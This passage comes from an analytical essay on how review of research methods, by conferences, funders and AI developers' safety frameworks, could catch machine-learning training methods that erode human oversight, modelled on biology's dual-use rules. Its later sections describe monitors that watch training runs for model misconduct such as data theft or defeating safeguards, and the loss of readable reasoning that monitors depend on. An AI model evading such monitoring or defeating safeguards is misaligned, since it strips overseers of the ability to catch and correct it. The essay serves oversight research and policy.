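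Lipsitch, who had given the 2024 policy an A minus, was much less certain about this one. He told Reardon that it could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials implement it. The 2025 suspensions give some support to both fears.

A larger gap is research that the government does not fund. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess certain dangerous agents, applies to private laboratories, but most other federal rules do not. A company with no federal money could therefore do an experiment that the government refuses to fund at a university, if it followed the rules on those agents. Officials have promised to explore further controls and acknowledge that a complete ban would need new legislation. One bill before the Senate, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a permanent security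 board to review high-risk proposals, but only those seeking federal funding.

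## What would carry over from biology to machine learning?

In both fields, expert reviewers usually see a project only after someone has noticed a possible danger and sent the project to them. Federal review of biology under the 2026 policy and ethics review at NeurIPS differ in most other ways, as the table shows.

| Feature | Federal review of biology | Ethics review at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
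| What triggers it | A scientist or agency thinks the work could have one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | A reviewer or area chair suspects a breach of the Code of Ethics |
| When it happens | Before funding, with yearly checks afterwards | After authors submit a finished paper |
| Who reviews | A body at the scientist's institution, then an independent national body | Volunteers chosen to judge ethical questions |
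| What reviewers see | A research plan, a risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan | The paper and its checklist |
| What reviewers can do | Advise an agency that can refuse to fund the work | Advise program chairs who can refuse to publish it |

In biology, the trigger is an outcome, so good intentions don't exempt a scientist. Parts of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics depend on what authors intend. For instance, NeurIPS refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", but that rule doesn't cover a method that increases lethality as a side effect. Hardly anyone sets out to weaken human oversight, so an outcome-based trigger would suit oversight risks better.

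Biologists go through review before they receive federal money, and the United States Government also suggests that journal editors review risky manuscripts more strictly than usual. A machine learning conference can review work only at this later stage, once a paper has been submitted. In 2026, ethics reviewers for NeurIPS could still receive emergency requests on August 13, long after authors had finished their experiments.

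The national body for biology must draw on thirteen fields, from microbiology and biosafety to law enforcement and ethics, while NeurIPS recruits people who nominate themselves through an online form. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), which proposes rules for new data on dangerous pathogens, argues that reviewers should be neither hostile to scientists nor drawn from the organizations that fund them. Conference volunteers meet that standard fairly well, but no rule requires any of them to understand how a training method could weaken oversight.

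Biology reviewers have to predict what an experiment will produce, whereas ethics reviewers at a conference can read the reported results, which is an advantage for spotting oversight risks. A reviewer of the self-rewarding method, for example, could have seen how often the model disagreed with people. But organizers don't always encourage ethics reviewers to look for such results. ACL Rolling Review tells them they need not verify equations or comment on experimental design, where a missing check would usually show up.

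Both sets of reviewers only advise, but a funding agency can prevent an experiment and a conference can't. In 2020, the NeurIPS chairs sent 13 papers to ethics advisers and accepted seven of them on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic data, according to Prunkl and colleagues. Organizers can also publish a paper with a warning, as SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, did in 2015 with a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers without their consent. NeurIPS may revoke a paper's publication and inform the authors' employers if the authors violated its code. These penalties can hurt authors, but other laboratories can still use a method they have already copied.

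### Research done only on a computer

Copying the biology rules for machine learning would also copy their exemption for purely computational research. The 2026 policy does not prohibit such research, even if scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". This means work in a country of concern, or work outside the United States by an institution or person of concern.

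Suppose a scientist at an American university uses an AI model to design a virus that resists every known drug. The policy lets a federal agency pay for the design. But no agency may fund her if she then proposes to make the virus in a laboratory and it could seriously harm society.

This division makes some sense in biology, because a design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. People often order the DNA from a company, which can check the order. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are among the signers of an open letter asking lawmakers to make such checks mandatory. Machine learning has no comparable step between design and use. Once researchers have written the code for a training method, they need only a model and enough computing power to run it.

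Officials have given computational research some attention. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The government set no deadline for the group and gave it no power to review or stop projects, and it is unclear whether the group has met. The group would not cover a training method that weakens oversight unless someone used the method in biology. The policy is due for review at least every four years, so officials can reconsider the exemption then.

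*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites interviews with 130 people who work near the boundary between biology and AI, in universities, government, industry and policy. Of these, 76% called the misuse of AI in biology an urgent concern and 74% wanted clearer standards. These answers are about misuse, so they don't show whether the same people worry about human oversight of AI.

### Proposals to treat AI research as dual-use

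Some researchers want to extend the biological approach to AI. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) adapt seven categories of risky biological research to language models. A federal advisory board drew up the categories in 2007, and they closely resemble the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. In the adapted version, disrupting immunity becomes outpacing defenses such as fact-checking software, and infecting new hosts becomes falling costs that let more people misuse a model. The category closest to oversight is resistance to treatment, which becomes unpredictable behavior "without any obvious robust control mechanism".

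They conclude that research on generative AI as a whole counts as dual-use research of concern, but they don't want to ban it. They recommend that independent testers check models for harm, that developers publish the results, and that new rules divide responsibility among developers, companies and users.

This conclusion is too broad for choosing which papers need ethics review, because a conference that adopted it would have to review every paper on language models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest a narrower test earlier. They point out that a kitchen knife can be a weapon, yet nobody blames its manufacturer, so a possible bad use is not enough. One criterion they consider is a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malice or negligence. Including negligence matters for oversight because it would cover a developer who carelessly drops a check.

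Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that safeguards should start early in the research process because AI is hard to govern, and that research ethics committees should help assess the risks. Universities already have such committees for studies on people, but they mostly consider direct effects on participants, and Prunkl and colleagues note that different committees often reach different decisions even on that question. A committee would need people who understand training methods before it could say much about oversight.

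Other researchers doubt that anyone should regulate AI research in this way. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on dual use in language research, recounts the argument that machine learning has too many uses for anyone to stop it from developing in harmful directions, and that regulators should forbid misuse instead. Forbidding misuse is a reasonable response to fraud, where someone commits a recognizable offense, but it is much less useful for oversight risks, because a company can lose a means of oversight by adopting a method and using it as intended.

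Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* against borrowing rules from any one field without asking whether publication there helps defenders more than attackers. In computer security, publishing a flaw tends to make people safer because the vendor can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user. Publishing instructions for making a new virus is more dangerous because some viruses still have no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is also hard to defend against. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting voices they recognize.

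Oversight risks are different again, because they usually come from developers who would prefer to avoid the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss unintended harms only in an appendix, where they suggest fixing the technology itself, before or after publication, as a key remedy. This is a reason for machine learning to borrow biology's early review but not its secrecy. A terrorist could learn from a detailed account of how a virus became more dangerous, but explaining in detail how a method weakens oversight would mainly help people who want to use the method safely.

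### Four differences that limit the comparison

Federal agencies control risky biology mainly through grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that generative AI developers typically rely on private money, so the threat of losing a grant means little to them. Biology has a milder form of this problem. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* notes that many earlier rules bound only scientists with government grants. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes a similar gap in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and wants Congress to close it. But NIH is the world's largest funder of basic research, so a rule on federal grants still reaches a large part of biology. Conferences can reach privately funded work because their rules apply to everyone who submits a paper, though a company can avoid those rules by not submitting.

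A training method is also harder to contain than a pathogen. Biologists can lock a laboratory and limit who handles its materials, but a training method is a few pages of text and some code. Conferences help it spread. NeurIPS, for example, asks authors to give enough information for others to reproduce their results. Withholding research may not contain it for long, either. Shevlane and Dafoe report that after OpenAI delayed the release of its larger GPT-2 language models in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. Instructions for making a pathogen can also spread as text, but people who obtain them still need materials, equipment and laboratory skills.

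Biologists can list dangerous outcomes because pathogens harm their hosts in a limited number of known ways. A general training method can be used in a tutoring program or a weapon, so no short list covers everything that could go wrong. Biology has some of this difficulty too. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe earlier guidance that asked scientists to consider scenarios "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage, and say that scientists could hardly put such language into practice. The list might be shorter for oversight risks than for AI harms in general, because people can supervise a model in only a few ways: they can check its answers, read its reasoning, approve its actions or correct it.

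The last difference is that the danger may come from combining several methods. Majority-vote training keeps human-written questions, and *Absolute Zero* keeps a computer that checks the answers, so each team could truthfully say it had kept an outside check. A third team could then combine the two methods so that a model wrote its own questions and voted on the answers, with no outside check left.

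Biologists can combine published findings, much as developers combine training methods. But someone still has to make the resulting pathogen, and anyone who wants federal money to do so must submit the experiment for review. A developer can combine two training methods without asking a conference for permission. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a paper by the family of methods likely to grow out of it rather than by its own weaknesses. They also reject the excuse that another group would soon have published the same idea. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

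### A draft trigger for oversight risks

The draft below illustrates how an outcome-based trigger could work for oversight. No conference or government uses it, and nobody has tested it. As in the biology policy, a paper would need a review only if it met two conditions. The first is that the method seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. The second is that the outcome could leave serious errors uncorrected in systems that many people rely on.

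| Biological outcome | Draft outcome for a training method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent becomes more harmful | The model can do more before anyone reviews its actions | Agents that change a search engine without waiting for approval |
| It disrupts immunity or weakens a vaccine | Training loses its last outside check on correctness | A reward based on the model's own confidence |
| It resists treatment or evades detection | People find it harder to correct the model or follow its reasoning | A model that reasons in lists of numbers |
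| It lasts longer or spreads more easily | The model's errors carry over into later training | A model that trains on its own scores |
| It infects new species or tissues | The model takes on tasks for which nobody has measured its errors | A model that attempts a task after seeing two examples |
| Its hosts become easier targets | People become less likely to notice a wrong answer | Training that rewards persuasive writing |
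| It returns after eradication | A failure that developers had fixed comes back | Further training that undoes a model's refusals |

Majority-vote training meets the second outcome because it uses no answer key, and the fourth because a wrong answer that wins one vote becomes more likely to win the next.

The second outcome has to be about whether an outside check remains during training. If it covered only papers with no outside check at any stage, it would miss almost every paper on majority-vote training, because researchers need the real answers to report how accurate their model became. Zuo and colleagues trained their model without the real answers, then used them to measure its accuracy. A company that adopts their method might have no real answers to compare with.

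The second part of the test is harder to apply. Zuo and colleagues mostly trained models on math problems, where a wrong answer harms nobody. A reviewer who considered only those experiments would let the paper through, but one who considered the whole family of methods would ask what happens when a company trains a model this way on medical or legal questions. Past experience supports the second approach. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 said the model's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but Shevlane and Dafoe note that later research had already begun to solve that problem.

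But judging whole families of methods would also flag harmless papers. For example, a paper might slightly speed up k-means, a standard method for sorting data into groups, which someone might use to organize holiday photos. The program picks a central point for each group, assigns every photo to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its photos, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. No person or outside test determines which groups are right, and a misplaced photo can affect the next round by pulling the central point toward it. A badly sorted album wouldn't seriously hurt anyone, but hospitals can use the same method to group patients, so a reviewer who considered the whole family might flag the paper.

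The reviewer could avoid this mistake by asking whether the new method removes a check that the usual method had. Majority-vote training removes the answer key that researchers would otherwise have used. A faster version of k-means removes no outside check on the groups, because earlier versions had none.

However, this comparison would soon miss too many methods. Once majority-vote training becomes common, the next paper on it would count as removing nothing, so reviewers would not flag it. ACL Rolling Review's rule about current norms has the same weakness. The draft could instead compare each method with how researchers did the same job in a fixed year, such as 2023. Reviewers would then still flag majority-vote training but not k-means. However, when a model takes on a job that no earlier system could do, they would have nothing to compare it with.

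## Which reviews of research would catch an oversight risk?

Suppose researchers propose majority-vote training for the first time and test it on math problems with known answers. They haven't considered what happens when nobody has an answer key and most of a model's attempts share a mistake. A review would catch this risk if it led them to explain the risk (which would earn at least a 3 on the 0-to-4 scale) or to add an outside check.

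Four kinds of review might catch an oversight risk. Authors could fill in a more probing questionnaire, a funder could require an ethics review before paying, a language model could check what the authors wrote, or a conference could require authors to measure how well people can still check the model. The first three already exist, but no conference appears to require the measurement.

| | Questionnaire | Funding review | Automated check | Required measurement |
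|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Authors choose to fill it in | Researchers apply for a grant | Authors choose to upload a draft | The method removes an outside check |
| Timing | Usually while writing the paper | Before most of the experiments | Shortly before submission | After training, before submission |
| Reviewer | Nobody, unless a reader responds | At least two faculty members | A language model | Paid checkers, then ordinary reviewers |
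| Information | Everything the authors know | A short proposal and a one-page statement | The paper and its checklist | Test results |
| Power | None | Can delay a grant or advise against it | None | The conference could return incomplete papers |
| Would it catch the risk? | Perhaps, through one open question | Perhaps, if a panelist thinks of it | Probably not | Yes, if the test covers shared mistakes |

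The existing reviews are unreliable here mainly because none of them includes a question about which outside check a method removes.

### A questionnaire about existential risk

An x-risk sheet is a questionnaire about existential risks, which are risks that could permanently limit humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) designed it in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* to help safety researchers analyze their own papers. Seven of its 15 items need a written answer, and the other eight are checkboxes. The table shows how the sheet might be filled in for the majority-vote paper.

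| Item | What authors consider | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | How the work reduces existential risk, directly or indirectly | It isn't meant to |
| 4 | A future in which the work saves many lives or does great good | Models learn from scientific problems that nobody has solved |
| 5 | Whether the results are fragile | Possibly, since the model must often be right to begin with |
| 6 | Whether AI could never far outperform people at the task | No |
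| 7 | Whether the approach depends strongly on expert supervision or human reliability | No, it needs no answer key |
| 8 | Whether it sacrifices capability or economic value | No, it saves the cost of labels |
| 9 | How it improves safety more than capability | It doesn't |
| 10 | How it could speed up general capabilities or existential risks | Developers could train on problems where nobody would notice a shared mistake |
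| 11–12 | Whether it advances ordinary capability tasks or general goals such as reasoning | Yes, both |
| 13 | Whether the skill goes with general ability in people | Yes |
| 14 | Whether it improves safety by way of capability | No |
| 15 | Anything else worth mentioning | Blank |

The source of the risk looks like a strength under item 7. Hendrycks and Mazeika count dependence on people as a weakness, citing a maxim that "Any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable." That makes sense for a safety technique, which shouldn't fail whenever someone makes a mistake. But the majority-vote paper can leave the box empty and appear to have one fewer problem.

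Items 9 and 11 to 13 correctly classify the paper as capability research, but they would classify almost any paper on training the same way. Item 12 lists 19 general goals, including efficiency and classification, so it would also apply to a paper on a faster k-means algorithm. If a conference sent every paper with item 12 ticked to ethics review, most would be false alarms.

Item 10 has the best chance of catching the risk because authors have to argue against their own work, but they could answer it by writing only that models will get better at math. Hendrycks and Mazeika include a completed sheet for a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. The answer to item 10 is that the team made a language model generate text more efficiently, which helps capability research. Item 12 is still unticked, on the grounds that the speedup was minor and other tools offered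 something similar. That is reasonable for one paper, but it leaves the same gap as the 2021 statements that attributed harms to a whole subfield.

Items 2 and 3 would be more useful if reversed, so that authors listed any safeguards their work weakens. Hendrycks and Mazeika include inspection and the separation of duties among the indirect contributors to safety. Separation of duties means that no single agent can control a system alone. Majority-vote training ends a separation of duties because the same model answers the questions and determines which answers are rewarded.

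Few researchers seem to have used the sheet. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in examples for five papers, and at least one paper on forecasting included its own, but no major conference appears to have adopted it. The sheet takes one team little time, but at an hour for each of the 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026, it would take authors about 12 working years in total. A single ten-minute question would take about two. It could be, "Which outside check does this method make unnecessary, and what would now catch an error?"

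One critic compared such forms to the safety questionnaires that students fill in just before a deadline. ThomasW, who worked for Hendrycks, replied in an online forum that people would exploit questionnaires, but could exploit blog posts and social influence more easily. A written answer at least gives readers a specific claim to challenge. This reply is a good one when someone reads the answers closely, as a funder might, but conference reviewers have little reason to do so. ThomasW would also be "a bit worried" if every conference used the sheets, and preferred to require them only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding. That would exempt the majority-vote paper. The single question is harder to exploit because authors can answer it without inventing a safety benefit.

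### Review before the money arrives

A good answer may still come too late to change the research. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development.

Stanford University reviews some AI research at that stage. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe the first year of a review that they designed and ran for grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It works as follows:

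1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, the principles that people in their field should follow to reduce them, and how they will apply those principles in their own design.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes on the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel has included computer scientists, philosophers, historians and doctors.
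4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some teams to respond. The exchange can go through several rounds.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and HAI takes the final decision. It releases no money until the review is over.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams to respond, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised a risk that the applicants hadn't mentioned. This is good evidence that outside readers can identify harms that applicants miss, though it doesn't show that they would identify an oversight risk.

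Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change, and one team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six others expected changes but had barely started their research. One researcher said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected, so even a funding review can come too late.

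These results probably make the review look better than it is. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of what the researchers thought beforehand, and some of those researchers had applied for the grant partly because of the review.

In a letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. The most common risks were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%), and worsening inequality (60%). The loss of human oversight was not among the seven most common. Stanford HAI didn't report how many of these projects changed.

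The review is still running. Applicants for Stanford HAI's 2026 Seed Grants, worth up to $75,000 each, had to submit a one-page statement by August 18, 2026. The institute invited proposals for new unsupervised and self-supervised learning methods, so a team could have applied for funding to develop majority-vote training.

The Ethics and Society Review's instructions would have given applicants little help in spotting the oversight risk. They suggest four common kinds of risk: unrepresentative data, leaving affected people out of the design, misuse, and harm to particular groups. Stanford HAI also prefers to judge a technology in the context where people will use it, such as a hospital or a school, and a general training method has no such context yet.

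But panelists have asked the right sort of question about other projects. When one team proposed an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged, the panel pointed out that the system could earn more reward by concentrating on the students who were easiest to keep engaged. A panelist who asked what else could earn a reward in majority-vote training would soon see that a shared mistake could. Stanford HAI also describes how panelists might respond to a tool that doctors could come to rely on uncritically. They might doubt that a promise to "augment" doctors rather than replace them is enough, and ask how the design would put it into practice.

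The panel could then ask the majority-vote team to set aside some labeled problems before the experiments and to stop training when accuracy on them fell. Shafayat and colleagues' results support this remedy.

A funding review takes more work than a questionnaire. Two panelists read each proposal, so the first year required at least 82 readings, plus meetings and correspondence. Stanford HAI suggests that a large funder might save time by adding one or two people to its existing review panels. A false alarm means a few pages of correspondence or a meeting for the team, and no team lost a grant because of one in the first year.

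Like the biology rules, the review has little power over companies that fund their own research. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before granting other scarce resources, such as permission to hire staff or interns. For expensive training methods, companies could also require it before granting computing time. But a company would then be reviewing itself, unless outside rules required a more independent review.

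### Help from a language model

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tested an automated assistant at NeurIPS 2024. Before submitting a paper, authors could upload a draft with its completed checklist. For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, the assistant gave GPT-4 the paper, the authors' answer and justification, and the conference's guidelines. GPT-4 returned comments and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Only the paper's authors saw the results.

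The assistant received 234 submissions, including 40 papers that authors uploaded twice. In a survey with 78 responses, over 70% of respondents found it useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or checklist. Authors tended to write much longer justifications in their second upload, but length is weak evidence of quality. The volunteers were also probably more open to such a tool than most authors.

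Of the 52 people who described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 said the assistant was too strict. The assistant usually made four to six points per question, or about 60 to 90 per paper, so a useful point about oversight could easily get lost.

The assistant would probably not make such a remark about the majority-vote paper. Suppose the authors answer "not applicable" to the question about societal impact and explain that their work is foundational. GPT-4 would compare this answer with the NeurIPS guidelines, which don't require papers on generic methods to describe remote applications. Its feedback might include a request for more detail, but nothing in the guidelines would direct it to the missing answer key.

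This question has also been harder than most for language models. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, Wielinga (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash fill in the checklist for about 80 NeurIPS 2024 papers and compared its answers with human annotators' answers. The model was right about 65% of the time on broader impacts, compared with roughly 94% or more on items such as experimental settings. It often answered "no" just because a paper had no section headed "Broader Impacts", even when the paper discussed effects on society elsewhere. It could miss the warning in *Absolute Zero* for the same reason.

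The annotators also agreed with one another less on broader impacts than on most other items. That disagreement doesn't fully explain the model's errors, because the model did even worse on a question about licenses, where people largely agreed. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best. A newer one would probably be better at finding scattered passages, but it still couldn't settle what counts as an adequate discussion when people disagree about that.

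For oversight risks, a conference could avoid much of the difficulty by asking a model about a paper's method rather than its impact. It could ask what decides whether an answer earns a reward during training, and whether that comes from outside the model being trained. Authors normally explain this in one place, as they do their experimental settings, so both people and models should answer more consistently. The conference could also run this check on every paper, without waiting for a reviewer to flag it.

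Screening papers with a model would produce many false alarms. If 1% of ICML's 24,661 submissions removed an outside check, and a model correctly classified 94% of those papers and 94% of the rest, it would find about 232 of the 247 relevant papers. It would also flag about 1,465 others, so 86% of the alarms would be false. At ten minutes per flagged paper, sorting them would take about 280 hours, which is a small job when divided among hundreds of area chairs.

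Authors might also tailor their writing to the model that assesses it. Goldberg and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much more lenient after they used AI to rewrite the justifications, even though the paper hadn't improved. This would be harder if the model were asked about the source of the reward, because authors would have to misdescribe their own method to get a better assessment. Ordinary reviewers read the method closely, and other researchers may try to reproduce it.

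### A measurement instead of a paragraph

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure how much a method improves safety and whether it also increases general capabilities, to see whether safety improves by more than it would have anyway. A conference could adapt this for capability research by having authors report how a method affects people's ability to check the model, alongside its performance gains.

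There are precedents for requiring measurements. On the NeurIPS checklist, authors already say whether they report error bars and the computing resources they used. The Ethics and Society Review gives applicants an example principle under which researchers test a public policy algorithm for discrimination and include the results in their article. Neither example is about oversight, but a similar question could cover it.

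The majority-vote paper could report how often training makes a model give the same wrong answer on nearly every attempt. Before training, disagreement among a model's attempts helps people decide which answers to check. In the earlier two-answer example, a model that starts out wrong 60% of the time has only about a 3% chance of giving the wrong answer on at least ten of its 11 attempts. After three rounds of training, the chance is almost 100%, so disagreement no longer alerts people to the error. Measuring this would take almost no extra work, because the paper already needs problems with known answers to measure accuracy.

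A broader test would have people check answers the model gave before and after training, without an answer key and with perhaps ten minutes for each. The paper would then report what share of the wrong answers the checkers caught. If that share fell from 80% to 65%, a standard statistical test with 200 wrong answers from each version would detect the drop about 96% of the time. With 50 from each, it would detect the drop only about half the time.

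The authors would also have to mix in right answers, or checkers could score perfectly by rejecting everything. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they would need 800 answers and about 133 hours of checking. A company could easily pay for that, but a graduate student might not be able to. A conference could reasonably require the cheap measurement in every paper that removes an outside check. It could require the test with people only when authors recommend the method for problems without known answers.

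At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one harmless method in 20 would fail the test with people by chance. A better model could also fail because its remaining mistakes are subtler. Suppose training cuts wrong answers from 40% to 10% of all answers, while the share of them that checkers catch falls from 80% to 65%. The errors that checkers miss then fall from 8% of all answers to 3.5%, so people are better off even though the remaining errors are harder to spot. Authors should therefore report both the share of errors that checkers catch and the share of all answers that are missed errors.

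A harder objection is that this test, like a small labeled set, works only where someone knows the right answers. Authors could partly address this by giving problems that specialists have solved to checkers with less training. That would show whether people can catch errors in work somewhat beyond their own ability. But the further the real problems are from the test problems, the less informative the result would be, and a good score could give developers false confidence. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge a similar worry that safety research might encourage companies to release models too early. A conference could reduce this danger by requiring authors to state which problems they used, so that a developer who wants to train on medical questions could see, for example, that the method was tested only on math.

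## Would the safety rules of AI developers and governments catch it?

A conference can review only what researchers submit, and the companies with the strongest models keep many of their training methods private. An oversight risk in one of those methods would have to be found under the company's own safety rules or the law.

### Methods that never reach a conference

In a 2020 NeurIPS paper, OpenAI described how it had trained GPT-3. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it left out the architecture, the data and the "training method", citing competition and safety.

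Publication can lag far behind a developer's first results, as it did with OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that an internal project in mid-2023 produced the first results that convinced him the training would scale. He recalls spending the night of those results at the office, wondering how to alert people to what was coming. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the training recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for its own model in January 2025, about a year and a half after OpenAI's first results.

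Outsiders can't count the methods a company keeps secret, so it is hard to say how typical this case is. Companies still publish some methods, as Anthropic did with *Constitutional AI*.

Some companies also review papers internally before submission. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked some authors to avoid a negative tone about its technology. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. As described, these reviews protect a company's reputation and its lead over competitors. They also cover only the paper, so a company can decide not to publish a method and still use it to train its next model.

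### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8. It sets out safeguards for four capability or usage thresholds, none of which a developer crosses just by adopting a new training method. Two are about helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The third is about AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and ability to carry out sabotage. The fourth is about automating research, and Anthropic would consider it met if, for example, AI seemed likely to "double the rate of progress" in AI itself.

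Abilities can also be hard to measure. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that its research threshold had been met required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

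The difference could affect who sees a training method. In the public versions of its risk reports, Anthropic may redact "technical details of our models and training methodologies". If a report covers a model past the research threshold and the redactions keep readers from judging the risk themselves, Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer, who sees almost everything. Anthropic's determination was about its progress as a company, so it may not trigger that review until a particular model crosses the threshold. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request an outside review.

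Training methods do come up in two other places. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including "training processes or data" that conflict with its Constitution, a public description of how its models should behave. A method that rewards the most common answer doesn't obviously conflict with such a description. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section arguing that the company's training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced models with pervasive hidden misalignment. That section does examine training, but only after the models exist. It also addresses models' goals, so a model that gives a wrong answer every time without aiming to deceive could pass.

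Anthropic's policy doesn't commit the company to keeping a model's reasoning readable. Anthropic does promise to use interpretability research in its alignment assessments, which could recover some of the insight people would lose if models stopped reasoning in text.

Even if a model crosses a threshold, work no longer stops automatically. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has presented the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to delay its own work only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

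### OpenAI's thresholds and its newer rules on training

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, relies on "thresholds we can measure to tell us when the models get capable enough" to pose a severe risk. Its main categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as areas with "mature evaluations". A new kind of oversight risk would find it harder to qualify, because nobody has developed a test for it yet.

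The self-improvement category comes closest to covering training methods, but it also depends on what a model can do. As quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The next level, "Critical", requires something like a superhuman research scientist. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI certifies its own results and never defines the "generational" improvement that would count. It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that models can complete, half the time, tasks that take people two months. That threshold would be easier to check, but it still measures what a model can do.

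These thresholds do have consequences. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

OpenAI had already begun to supervise training more closely, partly because of a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models while staff improved the monitoring. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing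 power as the activity it covers.

In August, the rule applied to training with tools, such as code or web access, for models of "Sol capability or higher" (Sol is an earlier OpenAI model). It might not have covered a run that used only math problems. By October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as Astra. But the monitors look for misconduct, such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and a model giving the same wrong answer repeatedly is not misconduct.

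The investigators read a model's "available reasoning", but OpenAI hasn't promised in its August post that this reasoning will remain available. The detectors for internal activity would still work on a model that reasoned in lists of numbers, though they can find only what developers have trained them to detect.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, comes closer to reviewing methods. The company wants structured safety documentation to be required "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", whatever the model has scored on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI calls full safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a system is safe enough, "an aspirational north star", and it was still writing the framework that would make the practice official.

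### Google DeepMind and readable reasoning

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, is also based on what models can do. Its "critical capability levels" are the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. They cover misuse, the automation of AI research and, on a more exploratory basis, a model's ability to undermine human control.

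Google DeepMind has addressed readable reasoning more directly than the other two companies have in their frameworks. When it added the levels on human control in February 2025, it suggested having an automated monitor read a model's written reasoning. It acknowledged that this monitoring would no longer be enough once models could reason effectively in ways people can't monitor. It did not promise to avoid building such models, or to hold a review before adopting a design like the looped one.

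In July 2025, researchers from all three companies and several other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper recommends that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and consider the result when deciding how to train the model. A developer who followed this advice would have to notice a switch to unreadable reasoning. However, the researchers' signatures did not make the recommendation binding on their companies.

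### Is ability the wrong trigger?

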